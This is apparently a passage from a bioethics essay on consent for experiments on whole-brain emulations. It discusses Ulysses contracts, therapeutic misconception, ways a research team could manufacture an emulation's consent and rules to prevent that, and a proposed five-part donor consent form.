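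Military enlistment is a harder case for the argument. A competent soldier who signs up for four years may go to prison for leaving after one. Governments defend this on grounds of national defence, and they usually set out the length of service, the pay and the penalties in public law. Ruth's form has none of these terms, and nobody's safety depends on whether an instance learns a list of names. If the emulation is a different person from Ruth, the institute would be attempting something even an army can't do, like holding a recruit's daughter to her mother's enlistment.

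### Asking others to overrule you

Some people with bipolar or psychotic disorders use a self-binding directive to ask their doctors in advance to overrule them. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. The Netherlands is one of very few places with legal rules for them. Its rules date from 2008, but van Melle and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that few patients complete one.

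Suppose Anneke has bipolar disorder and has twice refused treatment while manic. She lost her job the first time and her savings the second. While she is well, she and her clinician write a directive. Under the Dutch law on compulsory mental health care, the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), they have to describe when she should receive compulsory care, what it may consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. They also set an expiry date for the directive. Someone independent certifies that she can judge her own interests. If she later becomes manic in the way they described, her clinicians can ask a court to authorise the treatment despite her protests.

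Anneke's directive is a poor model for Ruth's form because it doesn't bind her while she is competent. The health lawyer Shirin Slabbers explains in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* that a patient can change or withdraw such a directive whenever she has capacity. Dutch law does allow doctors to override some competent refusals of compulsory care, if the patient's life is in acute danger or other people are at considerable risk of serious harm. But that power comes from the danger, and Anneke would be subject to it even if she had signed nothing. The same justification doesn't apply to an emulation that declines a memory test, because its refusal endangers nobody.

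In *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (2019), Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues argue that advance instructions should be able to override a patient's current preferences. Van Melle and colleagues cite a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder in which 69 per cent favoured including such a self-binding clause in their own directive. In an analysis of 565 written answers from the same survey, supporters mostly gave distorted thinking during a crisis as their reason. That reason doesn't apply to an emulation that is thinking clearly when it refuses.

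Anneke also knows what she is agreeing to. One patient told van Melle and colleagues that she learned something each time she fell ill and could then make her directive more detailed. Ruth had no such experience of being an emulation. Dutch law also permits compulsory care only for certain purposes, such as averting serious harm, stabilising the patient or restoring as much of her autonomy as possible, and research is not one of them.

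Even with these limits, it can be hard to tell when a directive should take effect. Another patient said that her directive still allowed a bit of excitement, but that her illness made it hard to judge when excitement was turning into hypomania. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed 21 people, nearly all of whom had a directive or had worked with patients who did. The interviewees raised practical problems like this one and tended not to share the ethicists' worry that a directive leaves no room for a change of mind. But people who choose to use directives are likely to approve of them. For an emulation, the outside assessors should decide whether a refusal is a malfunction.

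A self-binding directive could still be useful to a donor. Ruth might have written that she would probably panic on waking, and that the staff should not delete her during the first day even if she begged them to. If panic left the emulation unable to make decisions, the staff would have good reason to follow her instruction and try to calm it down. The instruction would not cover experiments, and it would lapse once the emulation could think clearly.

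### When it isn't safe to stop

When someone withdraws from research, staff may have to continue whatever keeps people safe, but this doesn't entitle them to finish the study. A patient who changes her mind during an operation still needs the surgeon to close the wound, and someone who leaves a drug trial may have to reduce the dose gradually. People who receive animal organs may need monitoring for years in case they pass an infection to others.

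Suppose the emulation itself agreed to a change in its hippocampus, which the team is making one region at a time. Halfway through, it becomes confused and asks them to stop. They can pause it immediately, as no surgeon can pause a patient, but then they have to choose between restoring the state they saved that morning and completing enough of the change to make it stable before they resume it. Restoring the earlier state erases everything the emulation has experienced since. That may not matter much after an afternoon, but after a simulated year it might amount to killing the instance that asked to stop.

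The team should therefore ask the emulation before starting which way out it would prefer, and check that it works. If no safe way out exists, a well-informed emulation may still accept the risk, as a kidney donor does in giving up an organ she can't get back. But Ruth can't accept it on the emulation's behalf, and the team can't begin the procedure before the emulation wakes up and then tell it that it is too late to stop.

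### Does it owe the institute anything?

An emulation that refuses isn't breaking a bargain, though some people will feel it is ungrateful, since it exists because Ruth signed and the institute paid. If the emulation is Ruth, her side of the bargain was to hand over her brain, which she has done, and if it isn't Ruth, it made no bargain.

Creating an emulation also doesn't justify harming it later. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's remark that he can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise, even if the rise helped her more than the punch hurt her. They also doubt that companies would give emulations lives good enough to make up for the harm. Farmers could give every cow a happy life before slaughter, but most shoppers seem to prefer cheaper meat.

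If anyone has an obligation here, it is probably the institute. Chomanski quotes Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who think that a person who runs a simulated world, and can adjust its inhabitants' minds and inflict disasters on them, would have "the obligations of a god".

The institute can fairly complain that it has to pay for electricity to run an emulation that takes part in nothing. It could offer the emulation other work, but Bradley and Saad doubt that pay can be fair when a worker has no real chance to look for another employer. An emulation also can't consent freely if it expects to be switched off for refusing, so before asking it anything, the institute has to promise to keep running it whatever it answers.

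### How to turn a no into a yes

If the institute doesn't want to accept the refusal, it can make it worthless in three ways.

A research team could get an emulation to agree in three ways. The first is to reset it to the moment before the question and ask again. A human volunteer who is asked repeatedly remembers and can complain, but the emulation would think it was hearing about the experiment for the first time. The second is to start many instances, ask them all and use one that agrees. The team could delete the others and make its twenty experimental copies from the one that agreed. The third is to edit the emulation until it agrees, perhaps by making it more trusting or less afraid of deletion.

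A team that repeatedly resets or copies the emulation and asks for its consent can get a yes by chance. Suppose each fresh start has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 attempts fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the team has about a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one yes. It should expect around three yeses and 27 refusals, but it needs to show the ethics committee only one recording. If each conversation lasts ten minutes and the emulation runs at a thousand times normal speed, the team can hold all 30 in sequence in 18 seconds. If the chance of a yes is only 1 per cent, 300 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one.

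The attempts would have to differ, because restarting the same state under the same conditions should produce the same answer. Random noise in the simulated neurons might be enough, or the team could change the interviewer or the wording. The method works on emulations that are in some doubt, as most people would be about an experiment like this, but not on one whose refusal is too firm for these changes to shift.

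Repeated asking also makes a yes almost useless as evidence. Suppose a reluctant emulation agrees one time in ten and a willing one agrees nine times in ten. If the team asks once, the willing emulation is nine times as likely to say yes. If the team asks up to 30 times and reports only a yes, the reluctant emulation has a 96 per cent chance of agreeing at least once, and the willing one is almost certain to. Someone who sees only the recorded yes can hardly tell which emulation gave it.

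Editing doesn't depend on chance, and some philosophers have defended something like it. Bradley and Saad discuss Steve Petersen's imaginary "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to order. Petersen thinks it is permissible to use it to make people who want above all to serve us. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to want to plunge into the Sun for science. Sun Probe knows it was designed this way and is delighted.

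Bradley and Saad find such cases doubtful, especially if the mission is trivial or the makers don't let the servant reflect on its values and change them. They add that Emma differs from both because OpenMind can't build her with the right values from the start and has to train them into her. The point applies even more strongly to Ruth's emulation. Sun Probe never wanted anything but its mission, while the emulation already had Ruth's values and used them to refuse. If the team edits the emulation so that it agrees, the agreement comes from values the team put there because the team disliked its refusal.

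### Rules for asking

A regulator could block all three methods, but at some cost.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body records every time the team asks, including instances it later deletes | Hidden refusals | Outsiders need access to the servers and to private conversations |
| The team asks one instance before copying it, and a refusal covers every instance started from that state | Resetting, and choosing among instances | One uncharacteristic refusal can block a study the emulation would usually accept |
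| The team may ask again only if the proposal or the evidence has changed, and must mention the earlier refusal | Wearing the emulation down | Genuine changes of mind may go unheard for a while |
| Every copy may leave, and the team may not replace it | One instance volunteering the others | Missing results |
| Nobody edits mood, trust or motivation in order to get an answer | Manufactured consent | The team has to accept a refusal that it puts down to a gloomy temperament |

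If a regulator required every instance to agree before the study starts, even an emulation that was nearly always willing could rarely volunteer. If each of twenty instances has a 0.9 probability of agreeing, independently of the others, there is only about a 12 per cent chance that all of them will.

It would be better to ask the original instance twice, some days apart, and to go ahead only if it agrees both times. If the two answers were independent, a reluctant emulation that agreed one time in ten would agree twice only one time in a hundred, while a willing one that agreed nine times in ten would agree twice 81 times in a hundred. In practice the instance will remember its first answer, so the second will partly show whether it regrets the first.

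Copies of a willing emulation may still back out. If each of the twenty copies has the same 0.9 probability of staying, the team should expect about two to leave. If ten leave, something is wrong, because that would happen in fewer than one in 100,000 studies if the copies were as willing as the team supposed. The team should then stop the whole study, even for the copies that stayed.

The ban on editing needs one exception. If the outside assessors find that panic or severe depression has left the emulation unable to make decisions, the team may treat it as a doctor would treat a patient, and ask again once it has recovered. The assessors must base that finding on something other than the emulation's answer. Nobody can fully enforce these rules, because a custodian could break them all with a hidden copy of the scan.

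### Edits that change how it decides

Experiments on mood and motivation raise a problem even for a team that follows every rule, because they can change what the emulation wants. Suppose the emulation is wary but agrees to let the team dampen the circuits that make it anxious for two weeks, and asks the team to restore its old settings afterwards. Two weeks later it is relaxed and happy, thinks its old worries were silly, and wants to keep the change.

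The team may begin an edit only if the emulation agreed to it beforehand. If later approval were enough, a team could justify any edit that made the emulation approve of it, including brainwashing. After the edit, the emulation can still refuse to continue, because it will undergo whatever comes next. Its enthusiasm for continuing is weaker evidence than a refusal would be, since it might be just as enthusiastic if the edit had damaged its ability to see what was wrong.

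Whether the team should keep the promise to restore the emulation depends on whether the edit has destroyed its capacity. If it has, the team should follow the emulation's earlier instructions, as Anneke's doctors follow hers. If the assessors find that it is still competent, the team can't overwrite it against its will, but could start the state saved before the edit as a separate instance and let the edited one carry on. The cautious emulation that asked to come back would then get roughly what it wanted, but there would be a second mind to support. The team has to explain this possibility before the edit, because an emulation that thinks its return is guaranteed hasn't understood what it is agreeing to.

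Bradley and Saad are wary of backups for this reason. Saving copies may reduce the risk of wrongly destroying someone, but it multiplies the number of minds people create. They ask who will make sure that nobody eventually destroys the backups, and how anyone would decide when to make one. For these experiments, at least the timing is easy to decide, because the team can save the state before every edit that might affect the emulation's judgement.

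Making a change in stages, with a fresh decision at each one, gives the emulation some experience of what it is choosing. But each change can also make it more willing to accept the next. Suppose the emulation's trust in the team can be set anywhere from 0 to 100. It starts at 50 and agrees to try 55. At 55 it trusts the team a little more, so it agrees to 60. After ten agreements it is at 100 and will accept anything the team suggests. It consented to every step, but at 50 it would have refused to go straight to 100.

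To prevent this, the emulation should set an upper limit before the first stage, say 65. If the edited instance later wants to go higher, the team can start an instance from the unedited state, show it recordings of the edited one and ask what it thinks. The unedited instance can't consent for the edited one, but the team should continue only if both agree. This may frustrate an edited instance that is competent and sincerely wants more, but the team would still be right to hesitate, as a doctor would be if a drug made a patient keep asking for higher doses.

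Some edits would make any decision the emulation made while they were in effect worthless, such as one that made it want only to please the staff. The emulation could perhaps agree beforehand to try this for an hour, with its restoration already arranged, but the team couldn't treat anything it said during that hour as permission for a second hour.

### If the emulation agrees, or doesn't answer

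When a well-informed emulation freely says yes, it gives contemporaneous consent, which is the subject's agreement at the time of the experiment. This consent authorizes the experiment, which Ruth's signature couldn't do. The institute still relies on Ruth's permission to keep the scan and start an emulation from it, and what she wrote is a useful check on the emulation's answer. If she had told everyone that she hated the idea of enhancement and her emulation was suddenly enthusiastic about it, the institute would have reason to search the calibration records for an edit that might explain the change.

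If the emulation neither agrees nor objects, the team can't treat its silence as consent, even if Ruth signed. Under Dutch law, when a psychiatric patient shows neither agreement nor resistance to care, a representative answers for them, and the representative's agreement lapses as soon as the patient resists. This makes sense for care that the patient may need, but the memory experiment isn't care, and a competent emulation can answer for itself, so the team has to wait until it does.

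If the emulation is only undecided, waiting takes the team little time. At a thousand times normal speed, it could think for what feels like a month in about 43 minutes. It might reread Ruth's form and decide that it still cares about whatever made her sign. It can give her signature as much weight as it likes, but the team can't use the signature to decide for it.

### When the donor refused and the emulation is willing

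The opposite problem arises when a donor has refused something her emulation might accept. Suppose Miriam lets researchers scan her brain and map its connections but writes that nobody may ever run the scan. The institute can't start an emulation just to find out whether it disagrees with her, because she refused to let anyone start one. Heinrichs describes 13 interviews in which dementia researchers gave written refusals more weight than written agreements. They thought a refusal should exclude a person from research, but that an agreement can't replace ordinary consent and a relative's objection will override it in practice.

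Suppose a later custodian loses Miriam's form and runs the scan anyway. The emulation is competent, learns what Miriam wrote, and says that it is glad to exist and would like a better memory. The argument about identity now supports its choice, because if it is Miriam, she may change her mind, and if it is somebody else, Miriam had no right to decide for it. It can therefore volunteer, provided that the team follows the rules for asking. But it can volunteer only itself, so the custodian still may not start anyone else from Miriam's scan. Nor does the fact that the emulation is glad to exist excuse the custodian for starting it against Miriam's wishes.

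The case is harder if Miriam allowed an emulation but ruled out enhancement experiments. The institute accepted her brain on that condition, so it made her a promise. If the emulation is Miriam, it can release the institute from the promise. If it isn't, the promise may still hold, but it binds only the institute. At the very least, the institute shouldn't suggest an experiment that it promised Miriam not to run. If the emulation raises the idea itself, the institute could let it move to a laboratory that made no such promise. If no other laboratory will take it, the institute has to choose between possibly breaking its word to a dead woman and denying a competent person a change they want to their own mind. Denying the change seems worse.

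## What must the donor be told, and what should the form allow?

Once an emulation can decide for itself, the donor no longer decides whether to enhance it. But she still has to decide whether anyone may scan her brain, start an emulation and work on it while it can't yet make its own decisions. Ruth signed a form that covered all this in a single phrase, though she needed to know much more, including some things nobody could have told her.

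### What the staff should have explained

The American rules on broad consent would have been a start, but they were written for samples, which can't feel anything. In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) uses a test that is easier to adapt. Patients have to understand whatever is material to their decision, such as facts that bear on their values and important aims. For example, they have to know about a risk of infertility but not the width of the needle. By that test, Ruth needed to hear at least ten things.

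| What Ruth needed to know | Why it could change her answer |
|---|---|
| Running the scan may create someone who can suffer | She might give her brain for study but not want anyone to exist because of it |
| The emulation may be a poor copy, and the team may discard earlier versions | She might imagine simply waking up, when the first versions could be confused or frightened |
| The team can copy, pause, reset and delete it | She might accept a risk once but not for twenty instances |
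| The team may want to change its memory, mood or values | It might stop caring about the people and causes that made her donate |
| It may run much faster or slower than a living brain | A short study could last a lifetime |
| Who will hold the scan, and whether they may sell it | She trusts the people she has met, who may be gone by then |
| Whether companies may profit from it | She might object to the profit, or to an emulation working unpaid |
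| The law may not treat the emulation as a person | Nobody may be able to enforce the promises she relies on |
| How the emulation can refuse, and who will hear it | She might agree only because she assumes it can leave |
| What happens to it when the study or the money ends | Deletion, storage and continued life are very different futures |

Vague warnings wouldn't have been enough for some of these. Ruth could have taken "The copy may be imperfect" to mean that the emulation might forget a few birthdays. If the institute had already emulated monkeys, the staff could have told her how many versions they discarded for each success, how long those versions ran and how many seemed distressed. If the institute had never emulated an animal, the staff needed to tell her that too.

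### How long is a thirty-day experiment?

A donor could easily miss how much speed matters, because the dates on a study plan would look harmless. Suppose the institute plans to run an emulation at 1,000 times normal speed for 30 days. The emulation would live through 30,000 days, or about 82 years. Ruth was 71 when she signed, so her emulation could live longer in that month than she did in her whole life.

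The same arithmetic applies when staff leave the emulation running unattended. The last column below shows the result for a weekend, from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning.

| Speed | A 30-day study, as the emulation lives it | The weekend, as the emulation lives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/600 of normal | 72 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Normal | 30 days | 2.6 days |
| 10 times normal | 10 months | 26 days |
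| 100 times normal | 8 years | Nearly 9 months |
| 1,000 times normal | 82 years | 7 years |

If a fault cut off the light and sound in the simulated room on Friday evening, the fastest emulation would have spent seven years in the dark by Monday. The team can prevent this by pausing the emulation whenever nobody is on duty. If staff were present for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, pausing would cut the experiment's running time by about three quarters.

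The slow speed in the table comes from a real project. Bradley and Saad mention a supercomputer simulation of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, which ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. At that speed, sixty years would pass outside while the emulation experienced five weeks. Within those weeks, it might learn that Ruth's children had died of old age.

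Nobody knows how long a human mind would stay healthy as software. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's performance drops sharply if the company runs her for more than a hundred years of her own time without a reset. A donor's form should therefore set time limits in subjective time, the time the emulation experiences.

### What nobody could have told her

For experiments nobody had designed yet, the staff could only have warned Ruth that later teams might use new methods and told her who would have to approve them.

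They also could not have told her what being an emulation is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it and it also changes what they care about. Having a first child is an everyday example. Paul also uses the example, as Jacobs describes it, of an offer to become a vampire. Nobody can know beforehand how being a vampire will feel, and someone who now loves sunbathing may come to find it repugnant.

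Becoming an emulation could be transformative in both ways even if the team never edited the emulation, and an experiment on motivation would deliberately change what it cared about. People considering having children can at least look after a friend's baby for a weekend, but Ruth could not try being an emulation beforehand.

People may be unable to imagine some harms, which Bradley and Saad call "alien harms". Bats presumably have sensory experiences radically unlike ours, and other minds might similarly be capable of kinds of suffering that we aren't. Emma's mind is based on human brains, but her training is so unusual that people may no longer be able to understand what her experiences are like. The same could happen with Ruth's emulation during calibration, or after enough edits.

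By definition, nobody can list an alien harm as a risk. A form that prohibited pain, isolation and terror could still leave the emulation exposed to a worse harm that has no name. It would be safer to let the emulation, or whoever speaks for it, stop a procedure without having to explain what is wrong.

### Is it enough to admit the ignorance?

Suppose the staff had told Ruth all this, and she had replied that she understood nobody knew what it would be like but still wanted to go ahead. People marry and have children without knowing what it will be like, and others accept their decisions. It can seem patronising to forbid a dying woman to make a choice because she can't know what it will be like.

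Philosophers have debated a similar problem in psychedelic therapy. Drugs such as psilocybin can produce experiences that patients can't imagine beforehand, and some patients have different values after treatment. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, thinks that many patients can still give informed consent. Someone with severe depression knows that she wants to escape her present condition. She can learn from research how often the treatment works, and from earlier patients what it did for them. Villiger cites a pooled estimate that 57 per cent of patients respond, and reports from two research centres that 0.9 per cent of participants had negative symptoms afterwards.

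He contrasts this patient with another of Paul's examples, a blind saxophonist who could have surgery to gain sight. The saxophonist has built a life he values around sound and touch, and sight might disrupt it. He has much more to lose than the depressed patient, so knowing that he wants a change isn't enough for him to decide.

Jacobs is more doubtful. He thinks medical consent both authorizes treatment, so that the doctor doesn't violate the patient's rights, and helps the patient choose what suits her values. A gambler can authorize a $20 bet without knowing the odds or the prize. Authorizing medical treatment takes more understanding than that, and Jacobs thinks well-prepared psychedelic patients have enough. But he thinks they can't judge whether the treatment suits their values, because it may change those values.

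He gives the example of a trial in which long-term smokers took psilocybin to help them quit. Those who succeeded often said that quitting was one of the least important effects. Villiger concedes that these smokers probably could not give informed consent, because they weren't desperate to escape their situation and had little idea what the treatment would mean for them.

Villiger borrows an argument that McKinnon made about gender transition: if staying as you are almost guarantees unhappiness, an unknown alternative can hardly be worse. This fits the depressed patient better than it fits Ruth, even though she was dying and had little to lose. Emulation could make things much worse than death, because she wouldn't suffer once dead, but an emulation could spend decades in misery. Ruth also had no response rate to go by and no earlier emulations to ask.

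Later donors could hear from existing emulations, but this evidence could mislead them. Only emulations that survived calibration will speak to them, and the custodian may have edited those emulations' moods. Jacobs remarks that a 0 per cent regret rate among vampires would be less reassuring than it sounds. Even if a hundred emulations all say they are glad, a donor needs to know how many the institute started and what it changed in those hundred.

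A donor can therefore consent to some things while admitting that she doesn't know what they will involve, but not to others. Nobody can ask an emulation whether it wants to exist before starting it, so someone has to accept that uncertainty in advance if one is ever to be started. Ruth could have agreed to an attempt, with strict limits on what the team could do and when it had to stop. Even then, if the emulation was not her, she could accept only the risks that a proxy may accept for someone else. Enhancement can wait until the emulation is able to answer. By then the team will have a specific proposal to describe, and the emulation will know what being an emulation is like. If an institute relied on Ruth's acceptance of the unknown instead, it would be using her ignorance to avoid telling the emulation what the team had since learned.

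### Mistaking research for rescue

Even if the staff explained everything correctly, Ruth might still have believed the experiments were meant to save her. Bioethicists call this a therapeutic misconception. It happens when participants don't grasp that research aims to produce knowledge, and assume the researchers will choose what is best for each of them.

Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* describes a college-educated 25-year-old woman in a trial of two drugs and a placebo. She could explain that treatments would be assigned at random, and she knew what "random" meant. When an interviewer asked how the researchers would choose her treatment, she said, "I hope it isn't by chance," and eventually decided it wasn't. In a study of 88 people in psychiatric research, published in 1987, 60 per cent were unaware that assignment was random and 44 per cent did not realise they might get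 a placebo.

The problem also occurs outside psychiatry. A later study tested a questionnaire on people in clinical trials at four academic medical centres, and 50.5 per cent showed at least one form of the misconception. The most common form, at 35 per cent, was the belief that a researcher's main task is to make sure the study helps the people in it, while 24.5 per cent thought the study would fit treatment to their individual needs and 15 per cent thought its purpose was to give each of them the best treatment available. Some people held more than one of these beliefs.

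Cancer patients in phase 1 trials are closer to Ruth's position. These trials are often the first in which people receive a new drug, and they mainly test its safety and dose. Fox News' *cancer trial participants may have misconceptions* reports a study of 95 such patients. Only 31 knew both that the trial was meant to help research and that the study, not their own doctor, determined their treatment. Fifty-nine put their chance of some personal benefit at 70 per cent or more. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) reports that scans showed a favourable response in 12.2 per cent of patients in trials run through one programme of the US National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2019. The 59 patients may have counted other benefits, such as closer monitoring, but their estimates were still far above that response rate.

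Heynemann and colleagues distinguish a therapeutic misconception from a misestimation, in which someone knows that she is in a study but misjudges her chances. Ruth could have made either mistake. It would be a misconception if she thought the team would edit her emulation's memory to repair it, and a misestimation if she understood the experiment but thought she would very probably wake up.

Scott Kim, quoted in Relias Media's *Therapeutic misconception not well understood*, says that seriously ill people mostly join trials hoping to benefit and talk about that because it is on their minds, which doesn't mean they "do not know what they're getting into". That is a fair warning against treating hope as incapacity. Ruth could hope to live again and still understand that the memory experiment was for other people's benefit. The staff could have checked by asking whether she would still sign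 if she were certain that the emulation would be someone else and would gain nothing from the experiments.

Researchers can encourage the mistake without meaning to. Psychiatric News mentions trials called BEST, MIRACL and PROVED, and says that investigators are reluctant to use the word "experiment". In the Fox News report, the bioethicist Mary Faith Marshall objects to consent forms that say "patient" where they mean "research participant". The risky words at Ruth's institute would be "revival", "waking up" and, above all, "you". A staff member who says "when we start you up" is telling a dying woman that she will survive, when nobody knows whether she will.

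### Experiments as the price of a second life

Even a donor who understands the research may think she has no choice but to accept it. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials* notes that for some people with advanced cancer, survival is the ultimate goal and a trial seems to offer the best chance of it. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* describes a survey of 170 participants, 55.9 per cent of whom said their doctors had offered no alternative to treatment in a trial. People can feel this pressure even when little is at stake. *Participants' Comprehension of the Informed Consent in an Epidemiological Study* reports that people in a study of dementia prevalence felt compelled to sign because they saw the form as a routine step, as in ordinary medical care.

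If the institute offers to run emulations only for donors who accept enhancement experiments, a donor who longs to survive will agree to the experiments whatever she thinks of them, so the institute would learn very little from her agreement about whether she approved. The institute wouldn't be threatening Ruth, since she would be no worse off if she declined. But if she agreed, her chance of survival would come partly from accepting risks to the emulation, which may be somebody else.

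The institute should therefore make the two decisions independent, and tell donors that refusing enhancement won't affect whether it attempts an emulation. This could be expensive, because it might have to calibrate and support emulations that never join a study. If it can't afford that, it can honestly offer storage and scanning alone.

A wish to be useful can influence a donor too. *Patients' decision to contribute to a biobank* (Bosisio, Barazzetti and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 22 people whom a Swiss hospital had asked for broad consent. Taking part seemed to raise patients' self-esteem at a time when they were ill and inactive. Most could barely recall what recruiters had told them, and only one mentioned that the biobank might share medical data. Of the 25,721 people the hospital had asked over two and a half years, 79 per cent agreed to let researchers use their samples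 and data in coded form. Poor recall is little cause for concern when the donation is a tube of blood, but for an emulation, the staff would need much better evidence that the donor had understood.

### A form in five parts

A form for Ruth could have had five parts. She would have answered yes or no to each of the first four, and a blank would have counted as no. The fifth would have had no box for saying yes.

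1. Storage and scanning: "The institute may preserve and scan my brain, trace its connections and study the scan. It may run models of small, isolated circuits, but not of the whole brain."
2. Running to restore function: "The institute may start an emulation and adjust it, but only to help it reach the point where it can decide for itself. It must stop if the emulation's advocate finds that it is suffering without a reasonable prospect of improvement."
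3. Observation: "Until the emulation can decide, staff may record what they need in order to care for it. After that, they may observe or test it only if it agrees."
4. Reversible enhancement: "The institute may propose temporary changes to the emulation. It may make them only if the emulation agrees, and my signature does not count as its agreement."
5. Irreversible edits: "Nobody may permanently change the emulation's memory, character or values on the strength of this form."

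Tiered consent usually divides research by field, such as cancer. Ruth's form would instead divide procedures by what they do to the emulation and who has to agree. The team can still classify a new technique by asking whether it restores function, whether they can undo it and whether the emulation has agreed. If the answer is unclear, the stricter part of the form applies.

It also helps that the form has only four questions, since a dying woman might not manage forty. Mikkelsen and colleagues point out that tiered consent relies on donors being able to choose a set of options that suits them, and Barnes and colleagues cite research suggesting that too many options can lead to worse decisions.

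The first part would hinder research little, except that some donors will agree to it and refuse the second, leaving the institute with excellent scans that it is not allowed to run. The second part would prevent the team from studying failed versions for their own sake. It might also force the team to abandon an emulation that another month of adjustment would have fixed.

Even observation could do harm, because the records could include secrets that Ruth's friends told her. Bradley and Saad say the company wrongs Emma in several ways, including by constantly monitoring her thoughts. If the emulation has to agree to being observed, psychologists can't watch how it behaves when it believes it is alone. Some findings will be less reliable because the emulation knows about the test, as already happens with human volunteers.

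The fourth part is the most expensive. The institute could pay for nineteen years of storage and a long calibration, and the emulation could then refuse. If 40 per cent of emulations agreed to a study that needed ten of them, the institute would have to calibrate about 25. Those that agreed might also be bolder than average, so a change in mood that suited them might not suit others.

Saving a copy doesn't by itself make a change reversible, because a reset erases the emulation's experiences since the copy was saved, and a competent emulation has the right to refuse one. The fourth part should therefore cover only changes that are brief in subjective time, that the team has already shown it can undo, and that don't affect the emulation's judgement or values. A slight improvement in memory for an afternoon might qualify. A change in what the emulation cares about belongs in the fifth part,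 even if there is a good backup.

Deletion also falls under the fifth part. The memory experiment would therefore be included, even though each change to the hippocampus is small, because the team plans to delete all twenty instances at the end of the day. It could store them instead, but it would then keep twenty minds that it might never run again. Researchers would lose the cheapest version of the experiment, but they could still propose an irreversible change to a competent emulation and ask for its own agreement.

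### Checking that the donor has understood

Before the institute accepts the form, someone other than the recruiter should ask Ruth to explain it in her own words. Her explanation should cover who the memory experiment is meant to help, whether the emulation could suffer, how long a thirty-day study might last for the emulation, and what happens if it says no. If she still thinks after a second explanation that the experiments are treatment, the institute should accept only her answer to the first part of the form, which covers storing and studying the scan, because that doesn't put an emulation at risk.

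The evidence suggests that explanations help. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) randomly divided 154 patients into two groups and told all of them about an imaginary trial for their own illness. One group first watched a 12-minute presentation on why researchers use methods such as random assignment. That group scored about five points lower for therapeutic misconception, on a scale from 10 to 50. Willingness to join the trial did not differ significantly between the groups, at 52.4 per cent of those who watched the presentation and 56.3 per cent of the others.

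The study was not designed to detect small changes in willingness, and its participants were not deciding about a real trial. A donor who signs mainly because she expects to wake up might well change her mind once she understands the odds. The institute would then lose her brain, but it never had valid permission to run her emulation. The check takes an hour or two of staff time, and a second conversation some days later would show what she remembered. A few donors will die before that second conversation, and the institute will have to go without their brains.

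### An advocate for each of them

Ruth also needed advice from someone with no stake in obtaining her brain. *Ethical Development of Artificial Amniotic Sac and Placenta Technology* recommends counselling by independent doctors for the first human trials of an artificial placenta, where worried parents may have inflated hopes. Such a doctor could have told Ruth that she was free to refuse, and that donating her brain to an ordinary brain bank would also help people.

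The emulation would need a different advocate, because its interests could conflict with Ruth's. She might have wanted the team to keep trying no matter what happened to the emulation, while a half-calibrated emulation might need them to stop. This advocate should be an organisation, since any person Ruth named might be dead nineteen years later. It should be in place before the first run, have access to the servers and be able to halt a procedure while outside reviewers examine it.

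This means that the institute will face delays, let outsiders see its unpublished work and pay a salary for as long as the emulation runs. The money should come from a fund that the institute sets aside before starting the emulation and can't take back. The fund would also pay for running or storing the emulation after the study. Small laboratories may be unable to afford this and would then have to leave emulation to larger ones.

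### An expiry date

The permission to start an emulation should lapse, perhaps 25 years after the donor's death. By then the staff she trusted will probably have left, and the technology may be nothing like what they described. The lapse must not be a reason to end the life of an emulation that is already running. Ruth could say on the form whether the institute should destroy the scan once the permission lapses or keep it without running it.

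Any expiry date will seem arbitrary, and some permissions will expire just before anyone can use the scans. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes rapid advances in tracing neurons, but warns that extending the methods to human brains may still be difficult. Nobody can therefore tell a donor whether 25 years is long enough. A deadline could also tempt a custodian to start an emulation before the methods are safe, so the advocate should be able to block a rushed start even if the permission then expires.

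### Limits on transfer

qntm's short story "Lena" (2021) is about a brain scan whose donor loses control of it. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, describes it as fiction in the tone of a Wikipedia article, following the first brain scan from its rise in 2031 to its obsolescence. In the story, a researcher named Miguel Acevedo agrees to the scan and at first helps to control how people use it. Others then copy it without his permission, and the courts rule that he can't stop them. He comes to wish that every copy could be deleted, but people go on running them as cheap labour long after his death.

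The story describes a realistic danger, although it isn't evidence of what will happen. Acevedo genuinely consented to the first scan, but his consent didn't protect the emulations that strangers ran decades later. Doris Stauffer's body and 23andMe's data also ended up with people nobody had in mind at the start. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company prepares special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

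Ruth's form should have required the institute to keep the scan on its own servers and let outside researchers study it there but not download it. The institute could transfer it only to a custodian that had accepted every condition in writing, and only after giving the advocate time to object. If the institute went bankrupt, the scan would go to a non-profit organisation that Ruth had approved or be destroyed, and creditors could not sell it. A running emulation that could decide for itself would have to agree to any move.

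These limits would make it harder for other scientists to check the institute's results, and they conflict with funders' rules on publishing data. Companies would also pay less for access to a scan they couldn't own or resell. The institute could make such checks easier by publishing summary measurements and running other teams' analyses on its servers.
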